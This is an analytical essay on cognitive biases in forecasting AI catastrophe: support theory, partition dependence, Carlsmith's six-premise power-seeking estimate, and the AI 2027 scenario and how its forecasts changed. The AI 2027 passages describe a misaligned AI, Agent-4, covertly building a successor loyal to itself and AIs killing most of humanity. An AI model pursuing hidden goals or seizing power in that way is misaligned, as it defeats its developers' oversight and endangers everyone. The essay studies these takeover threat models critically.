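Dread is a different explanation. Risks tend to frighten people more when they are unfamiliar, hard to control and able to kill many people at once, and extinction by AI is all three. In the British survey, 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern found with many technologies: the riskier people think something is, the less useful they tend to think it is. If a general feeling about AI drives both judgements,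 people who dread it should expect little good from it. There would then be optimists and pessimists, but relatively few people who think AI could lead to either utopia or disaster.

People can dread an outcome without thinking it's likely, though. In the British survey, the idea that people would prefer AI's company to each other's was one of the two most worrying, but only 18% thought it would happen.

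Narrative absorption, which psychologists also call transportation, happens when people get so caught up in a story that they stop arguing with it. To test this, researchers would have to present the same claims about AI to one group as a story and to another as a plain list. None of these studies made that comparison. Cave and colleagues used single sentences, Hoes and Gilardi used headlines, and Soares gave a talk that Kestin then challenged. Availability could explain Hoes and Gilardi's result, but participants may also just have learned that serious people worry about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure how easily examples came to mind or how much dread participants felt.

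Stories can also broaden what people imagine. In an experiment described in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people named possible harms, which researchers sorted into 17 types. Three types (worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers from people who didn't read stories. Answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about 5 types without stories, 8 with stories and 13 when people also discussed the stories interactively (Shannon entropies of 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70). Much of the gain came with the discussion, and the experiment covered only harms. Still, the number and variety of stories may matter more than whether people hear stories at all.

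### Who gains from extreme stories

News coverage may not explain public pessimism about AI, because the evidence that the coverage is negative is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis of three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times* that found more positive coverage than negative. They also cite research that found newspaper headlines became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT. In the technology magazine *WIRED*, both positive and negative sentiment grew stronger over time, which is closer to polarisation than to growing pessimism. Piper and Pearman's comparison estimated that North American articles were less likely to be negative when they were about AI than when they were about other subjects.

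Stories of AI utopia and AI disaster can both attract attention, which benefits editors. The press also publishes attacks on warnings of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared belief in it to a religion.

Utopian stories help AI developers sell products and attract investors. Hautala and Heino cite research that found Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were leading promoters of such stories. Some critics think extinction stories help developers too, because they make the technology sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and fear grew together, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made people more worried. Developers also have a reason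 to play down extinction, because frightened voters may demand regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction from AI haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. A campaigner who wanted only to recruit as many people as possible might therefore stop mentioning extinction.

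Even a strong interest in a claim doesn't make it false. Drug companies profit when people believe their drugs work, and sometimes the drugs do work. Interests matter most when we have to take someone's word for something, as with a chief executive's private estimate of the risk, and much less when the argument is public and anyone can check its steps. People can also report results that don't suit them. Hoes dismissed extinction by AI as "sci-fi doom" when she announced her study, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, yet her results contradicted a common criticism of people who warn about extinction. Soares's obvious stake in the success of his own talk is a good reason for someone else to repeat the survey with a control group, but it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

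## How listing more causes or more steps changes a probability

A plain list, with no story attached, can also change how likely people think something is. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category called "All Other Problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

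Two more groups of students saw the tree with three of its six branches missing. The instructions warned them that the remaining branches probably didn't cover everything. On average, students moved only a small part of the missing branches' share into "other", while a student who noticed the gaps would have moved all of it. Professional mechanics did the same task.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What "other" should have been |
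| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches they could still see. On the first pruned tree, for example, students raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%.

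On the same pruned tree, mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made 41% of the adjustment they should have made, while students made 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but these figures suggest they did somewhat better than that. The comparison includes only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better, though still not fully.

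Anyone listing the ways AI could cause a catastrophe has the same difficulty, and has no equivalent of a repair manual to check the list against. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures in general to be less likely, so an incomplete list of dangers can make the total danger look too small. An incomplete list of outcomes could instead make a respondent look polarised. If a survey asks about utopia, disaster and "anything else", people will probably give too low a probability to "anything else", which contains every ordinary future.

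### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

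P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of the cases it contains. If A consists of two cases that can't both happen, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Under the first part, naming the cases raises A's support, or at least doesn't lower it. Under the second, which Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky added in 1997, judging each case separately and adding up the results can raise support further. The list may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or make each case seem more credible.

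Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 for someone and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9. That person will put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% (1/10). If the question instead lists "a catastrophe from AIs seizing power, an AI-designed pandemic, a war fought by AIs or anything else AI does", the support might double to 2, which raises the answer to 18% (2/11). But we could also unpack "no catastrophe" by mentioning that regulators might step in, progress might stall and safety research might succeed. If that doubles its support to 18, the answer returns to 10% (2/20).

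In this theory, the probabilities people give for an event happening and not happening always add up to 100%, because both come from the same two amounts of support. Comparing the two answers is a useful check for other wording effects, but it may not reveal that a one-sided list has inflated one of them.

When people judge more than two possibilities one at a time, they compare each one with all the others lumped together. The probabilities they give the parts then add up to more than the probability they give the whole, which is called subadditivity. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, cites a study in which physicians gave various prognoses for a hypothetical heart patient probabilities that totalled 164% on average. Political experts have also produced inflated totals. Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity is weaker when people estimate how often something happens rather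 than the probability of a single event. This finding is hard to apply to AI, because there is only one future to count.

### The search for a lost hunter

Hill tested the theory on 32 men who had planned searches for missing people. Search planners in North America learn to divide a map into segments and give each one a probability. They also give a probability to a residual category, the "rest of the world", which means that the person has left the search area.

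Each planner studied a map of the area where a deer hunter had gone missing, with a search area of 29 square kilometres. On average, they put the chance that he was inside the search area at 80% and the chance that he was outside it at 17%. Half of them then estimated the chance that he was in each of five segments of the search area, while the other half estimated the chance that he had left it by each of five routes.

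| Group | First estimate for the whole | Sum of the five parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged five segments inside the area | 82% | 107% |
| Judged five routes out of the area | 19% | 72% |

Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total probability than they had given the whole, and the most experienced did no better than the rest. Some planners may have misread the question about routes as "if he left, which way did he go?" Their answers would then total 100%, and the totals in that group varied widely between planners. That misreading seems less likely for the five segments.

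When Hill asked again for the overall probability that the hunter was outside, planners who had considered the routes raised their estimate from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. So thinking through the parts changed the overall estimates much less than the totals in the table would suggest. The hunter was fictional, so we can't say which estimates were more accurate.

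A residual that starts too low can stay too low for a long time. Suppose one sweep of the area has a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is there. After a sweep that finds nobody, a planner who began with a 20% chance that the hunter was outside the area should raise it to 33%, which is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5). A planner who began with 5% should raise it to only 9.5%, and would need four failed sweeps to get above 33%. Both planners update correctly, but the one who began with 5% might spend an extra day searching the wrong area.

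### When a breakdown makes something seem less likely

Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that people react differently when each cause on a list comes with its own probability. In their first experiment, everyone read that a person has a 58% chance of catching a bacterial infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single kind of flea, a second about seven kinds, and a third about the same seven with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. The 376 people in the analysis then used a slider without numbers to mark how likely infection was, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 to 100.

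The average was 56 for one flea, 61 for seven fleas and 48 for seven fleas with probabilities. Karmarkar and Kupor think that seeing several small numbers leads people to dwell on how unlikely each route is, and then to do something closer to averaging than adding. In another experiment, they told one group that a medicine causes headaches in 70% of people, and told a second group about the same 70% plus a further 0.001% who get a headache by another route. The second group rated headaches as less likely, even though their total was higher.

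A slider measures an impression, so these people may have understood the 58%. But a report that splits a 10% risk from AI into five routes of 2% each could leave readers less worried than one that gives only the 10%.

The choice of examples also matters. In a 2004 study, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from "disease", apparently because the examples made them think of unusual ways to die. People who know very little about a subject also sometimes give low probabilities to both of two opposite answers. In 1999, Laura Macchi and colleagues told people that two liquids had different freezing points and asked how likely each was to have the higher one. The probabilities added up to less than 100%, which support theory's formula doesn't allow. Someone who finds both AI utopia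 and AI disaster hard to believe might likewise give both a low probability in a survey.

### How many boxes the question has

The number of categories can affect people's probabilities even when the descriptions stay the same. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probabilities are biased towards an even split across the categories they are offered, an effect called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by treating every category as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

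Clemen and Canan Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the answer as a weighted average of the person's evidence and an even split. With n categories, a weight w on the even split and a probability p that the evidence supports, this gives

answer = (1 − w) × p + w × (1/n)

Take someone whose evidence supports a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and who puts a 30% weight on an even split. If "catastrophe" is one category on the list, the answers look like this:

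| Number of categories | Even split | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 2% | 4.1% |

The person has the same evidence in every row. If three of a survey's five categories are catastrophes, and the evidence supports a total of 5% for them, the same person will give them a total of 21.5%. The bias also lowers pessimists' estimates. Someone whose evidence supports 90% will say 78% when catastrophe is one of two categories and 66% when it is one of ten.

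Partition dependence could make people look more polarised than they are. Suppose a person's evidence supports a 20% chance that AI leads to either utopia or disaster. If a list offers only those two outcomes and "something else", the person would give the two extremes 34% in total. If the list divides "something else" into good, middling and bad outcomes, the total would fall to 26%.

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman tested whether a small change of wording is enough to produce this by repeating several experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans. One question can be worded as "will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?", which suggests two possibilities, or as "will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?", which suggests seven. Most of the original findings held up, but with weaker effects, and an experiment in which people chose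 between bets instead of giving probabilities didn't consistently replicate. The 30% weight in the example above may therefore be too high for many questions.

The even split can't fully explain the fault-tree results either. On the full tree, someone who ignored all evidence and split evenly would give a total of 57% to the four of seven categories that the pruned tree covers with "other". On the pruned tree, they would give "other" 25%, which is 32 percentage points less. Students' answers fell by 33 points, from 46.8% to 14.0%, but they plainly weren't splitting evenly, so forgetting about the missing branches must have played a part.

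Clemen and Ulu's model also suggests a way to remove the bias. Suppose the evidence supports 20% for a bad outcome and 5% for a very bad one. Our person answers 32.5% to the yes-or-no question "will it be bad or very bad?" and 29% to the yes-or-no question "will it be bad?" Both answers include 15 points from the even split, so subtracting one from the other removes those points and leaves 3.5. Doing this for every outcome gives differences that total 70 points, and dividing 3.5 by 70 recovers the original 5%. Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that a method based on this property works on real people, whose answers follow the formula less exactly.

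### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

Adding a cause to a list can raise the true chance that at least one of them happens but never lower it, while adding a required step can lower the chance that all of them happen but never raise it.

The best-known estimate of this second kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AIs that people failed to control would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He broke this outcome into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

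| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
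| Some deployed AIs seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Four of the six premises are more likely than not, and the other two each have a probability of 40%, yet the product is only about 5%. Doing the multiplication is useful because a reader who found each premise plausible could easily think the conclusion had close to even odds.

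In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the increase, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9%. He must have raised the probability of at least one other premise or stopped relying only on the multiplication.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that estimates of this kind tend to be too low, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In one of his examples, from August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but the 50% estimates were questionable because whatever got Trump through the first three stages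 would probably have helped him in the fourth.

People often forget to make this kind of adjustment. Suppose there is a 40% chance that safe AIs are much harder to build, which is Carlsmith's third premise. Suppose also that damaging power-seeking, his fourth, has a 65% chance if they are much harder to build but only a 10% chance if they aren't. The chance that both premises hold is 40% × 65%, or 26%. A careless forecaster would instead multiply 40% by the overall chance of damaging power-seeking, which is 32%, and get 12.8%, less than half the correct figure. Carlsmith avoided this error on paper by stating each premise conditionally, but it is hard to imagine being five steps into a future you think unlikely.

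People are also reluctant to say that anything is 95% or 99% likely. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious person who says 80% for each will get 26%. The same caution makes the answer too high when the steps are unlikely. If the right probability for each of three steps is 10%, the product is 0.1%, but someone who says 20% for each will get 0.8%, which is eight times too high. So this part of the objection is strong only if the steps really are likely, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

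Experiments on simpler chains suggest that people who don't multiply make a worse mistake in the other direction. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for the probability that three events would all happen. In the basic version, they saw three spinners and judged the chance that every arrow would stop on black. If the spinners' individual chances are about 60%, 35% and 71%, the right answer is about 15%. As a group, participants greatly overestimated such probabilities. Fewer than half consistently avoided the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

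Spinners are independent and their odds are visible, so their odds are easy to multiply. For AI, every number in the chain is a guess. Suppose we merge Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises into one question: if people have strong incentives to deploy these AIs, will the AIs permanently disempower humanity? Multiplying his three probabilities gives 10.4%. Someone asked the merged question might well say 30%, which would raise the final estimate from 5% to 15%. Yudkowsky would doubt the 10.4%, and Fischhoff's results are a reason to doubt the 30%, but neither objection shows which number is closer to the truth.

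A chain of steps can also produce a high probability. Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021 and, using the same six premises, put the risk at 77% or more. Their estimates differed mainly because they disagreed about AI.

### Many routes to ruin

A chain of steps also covers only one route to an outcome. Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI, so an estimate of the total risk from AI has to add those separately.

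Soares goes further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argues that survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. Researchers must solve the technical problem of making a very powerful AI do what they intend. Someone must find a way to use that AI to prevent others from building a dangerous one, and the organisation that gets there first must have enough time and sense to carry this out. He thinks humanity is probably lost if any one of these fails.

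By that argument, humanity can be likely to fail even if it is likely to meet each requirement for survival. If there are six requirements and each has an 80% chance of being met given the earlier ones, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving and a 74% chance of ruin. But this is also a chain of stages, so Yudkowsky's objections to such chains apply to it. The requirements may not all be necessary, since a world where AI develops slowly might get several attempts at a problem that Soares thinks it must solve the first time. They may also be correlated, because a world competent enough to meet the first is more likely to meet the second.

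Listing separate routes to ruin has similar problems. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance that at least one happens. If all five depend on the same underlying failure, the total could be as low as 10%. Support theory also gives a reason to expect a long list of dangers to raise people's estimates too much, just as a long list of requirements for a danger may lower them too much. People on either side can honestly choose the format that makes their own view look natural.

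### Checks for a forecaster

Forecasters can also test their own estimates by asking for them in another way.

- Estimate the whole before the parts. If the parts then add up to more, work out whether the whole was too low or the parts too high. Scaling everything down to 100% makes the numbers consistent without answering that question.
- Take a named category off the list and estimate again. Its probability should move into "everything else". If it spreads to the other named categories, the residual was probably too small to begin with.
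- Unpack both sides in similar detail. Hill suggests having half of a planning team think through ways the person could still be in the search area, while the other half thinks through ways out. He also warns that dwelling only on the ways out could lead planners to abandon the right area too soon.
- Ask the same question with three categories and with ten. A probability that moves a lot was partly a product of the list.
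- In a chain, write "given everything above" beside each step, and try merging two steps to see whether the product changes.
- Build a second chain for the opposite outcome, with its own steps. If the chain for catastrophe gives 5% and the chain for avoiding it gives 26%, then 69% of the probability is missing, and at least one of the chains has left out a route or has a step whose probability is too low.

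## AI 2027: a detailed story with two endings

*AI 2027* is the best-known AI scenario of recent years. Unlike Carlsmith's six-step chain, it is told as a story, with dozens of steps that each have a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had read it.

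The story covers 2025 and 2026 in a few large steps, then goes month by month from January 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AIs to help build the next. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. By March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, and by September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, and it plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the developers. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this, and in October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

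At this point the reader picks an ending. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to continue, and by December OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, switches to AIs whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of executives and officials.

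Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Working out the details made them notice questions they had missed, and concrete predictions let people check later who was right. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but they still called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives another reason for writing a scenario, which is that people find it "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, an effect that also worries the critics.

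### Futures outside the two endings

Both endings of AI 2027, near-extinction after the race and survival after the slowdown, depend on everything that happens before the October vote. Suppose a reader gives that shared story a 5% chance of being roughly right, and thinks the committee would then be 70% likely to race. The race ending has a 3.5% chance and the slowdown ending 1.5%, which leaves 95% for futures that neither ending describes. A reader who reaches the vote and sees only two buttons could easily take the two endings for the only possibilities.

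AI could improve much more slowly than it does in AI 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate for a similar interval was two years, with about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

AI 2027 describes itself as "one of many possible futures". It invited readers to write their own branches and offered prizes for the best ones. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for a more hopeful path from the same premises. Lifland says they added the second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. The second ending probably helped with that, but having two can give the false impression that the future is a choice between them.

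They also tried for a while to write a slowdown that would work even if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe, but Lifland says they couldn't find a version with realistic politics. Their failure may be evidence that such a future is unlikely, or only that it is hard to write.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a reviewer at Soares's institute, MIRI, calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

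Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote, but he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since published several that match neither of AI 2027's two endings. In October 2025 they described how the head of an AI company could secretly take over the world, which the project said "didn't quite happen" in the original. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. In July 2026 the project released a plan for an international deal that would stretch the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", as Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026).

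### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, according to *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

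The second group gave the more specific event over three times the probability. This is the conjunction fallacy, which Fischhoff also found when people judged spinners. An invasion supplies a reason for a suspension of relations that would otherwise seem unexplained, and the forecasters apparently judged how coherent the story was.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Poland was under martial law, and the second question may have reminded people of a danger the first group overlooked. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the longer question improved people's judgement of the risk. A detailed AI scenario could help readers in the same way, by showing them a route to disaster they hadn't considered.

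Some critics of the research think people just read the questions differently from logicians. For example, people might take "a suspension of relations" to mean a suspension without an invasion. This explanation is harder to defend for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which students picked a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it turned up within 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so it is the worse bet. Yet 65% of the students playing for real money chose it, presumably because it looked more typical of a mostly green die.

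### What ten details cost

If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader could therefore find every detail plausible even though the story as a whole is very probably wrong.

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay aimed partly at people who predict the future, Yudkowsky warned that details make a story more convincing when they should make it less so. He advised treating each detail as a burden and asking separately how anyone could know it.

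He also warns against multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises. The two warnings are compatible because the details of a story are seldom independent. If China has stolen Agent-2, a Chinese company is more likely to be close behind in October, and the committee is more likely to feel pressure to race. Suppose a story has ten details, where the first has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 95% chance given the ones before it. The whole story then has about a 50% chance. If the ten details always occur together or not at all, the story has an 80% chance, the same as the first detail.

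But Lifland thinks the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs in the story end up with, so they could not give the exact story a higher chance than that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, the good-story bias, in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Correcting for this bias doesn't necessarily mean worrying less about AI. Bostrom observed that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, and thought such an extinction might be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors. Someone who corrects for the bias should put less probability on plot points like whistleblowers and 6–4 votes, but would still have to decide whether to move that probability to an uneventful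 future or an undramatic catastrophe.

### Whether the scenario exploits the bias

*AI 2027* has the features that Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about. It has spies, a leaked memo and a close vote, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. His co-authors joke on the website that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

The authors don't give their story a high probability, as we would expect if its detail had fooled them. Besides the low figure for the AIs' goals, Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans at less than 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. So even if AI did take over, many of them thought the deaths in the race ending were about as likely as not. A reader commenting on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quotes a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence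 (AGI) by 2027, meaning an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. People who spend a year imagining one kind of future may still overestimate the chance of that kind in general, and these numbers can't rule that out.

There is less evidence about how readers responded. Lifland says more readers than he expected focused on the dates, some of them on 2027 exactly, though he thinks many people were right to take fast progress more seriously. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes news reports for substantial errors, including a *Guardian* article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction".

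A version of the Poland experiment could measure the effect. Researchers could ask one group how likely AI is to take over by 2030, and a comparable group how likely it is that China steals an American AI, a committee votes to keep racing, and AI then takes over by 2030. If the second group gave a higher probability, the added detail either misled them or reminded them of something the first group had missed.

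The charge seems fair as a warning to readers, but it is weaker as a criticism of the authors, who published their doubts alongside the story. Doubting the story is also a weak reason to doubt an AI takeover, which could happen without the theft, memo or committee that the story describes.

### Modal and median dates

Much of the confusion about the title comes from mixing up the median with the mode, which is the single likeliest year. A note that the authors added to the website in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their mode for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Here is an invented forecast with the same shape:

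| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 77% |
| Later or never | 23% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, and the median, the year when the running total passes 50%, is 2030. Someone with this forecast can call 2027 the most likely year and still bet heavily against it, because 2027 has an 83% chance of being wrong.

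The most likely storyline can also be improbable. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. The most likely story over three years is then one in which nothing extremely strange happens, but it has only a 33% chance (0.97³⁶). A writer who chose the most likely event each month would therefore write a story that was too uneventful. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more wild events, even though critics could easily have attacked each one.

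Choosing the most likely length for every stage tends to make a story too fast, because a stage can run late by much more than it can finish early. If a story has three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three, choosing the most likely length for each gives a total of three years. That total has a 22% chance, while a total of five years has a 43% chance.

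The authors wrote the story forward, one period at a time, but Lifland says they based its overall pace on Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. That median had moved later by the time they published, but they left the story mostly unchanged because shifting it by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. A practical drawback of detailed scenarios is that they take much longer to update than a numerical forecast.

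### titotal's critique

The scenario came with numerical models of when the key AIs would arrive. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of these models.

One target was a model based on "time horizons", a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can handle, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. One version of the model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6, the third takes 3.24, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

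4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite after three years and four months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. titotal objected that the shape of this curve largely determined the answer, that AI 2027 gave little justification for it, and that it fitted the past data badly.

The AI 2027 team accepted part of this criticism. In July 2025 they announced changes that moved the model's median about a year and a half later, but they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. They also corrected a graph on the website that showed a curve the model hadn't produced. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. But he rejected nearly all of titotal's arguments against the value of this sort of exercise.

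In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland explains that he had already expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. His own median for a superhuman coder was therefore 2030, while the model's was December 2028. He also says the model mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning and had little influence on the dates in the story. titotal's critique thus removed some of the support for 2027 but didn't show that the date was wrong.

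### The scenario against events

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, judged that progress was about a month behind the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, graded it more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the quantities they had forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on a coding test was 74.5% by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

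The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure made the scenario look more accurate than it was, because it relied mostly on measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the scenario's authors estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted.

By August 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. They considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, since the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story.

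In November the gap in research speed closed abruptly. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The table shows how Kokotajlo's median forecasts have changed, including the revision that the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced in April.

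| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | About 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The forecasts use different milestones, but they plainly moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for AI research. Everyone who wrote the November update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

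METR's estimate covers one company and is rough. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, and they couldn't settle on an explanation. titotal had criticised an earlier model for reaching 2027 too easily, but its replacement made that date too hard to reach.

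Other people have shortened their forecasts too. In the roundup *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months, but he also includes a section on the many sceptics.

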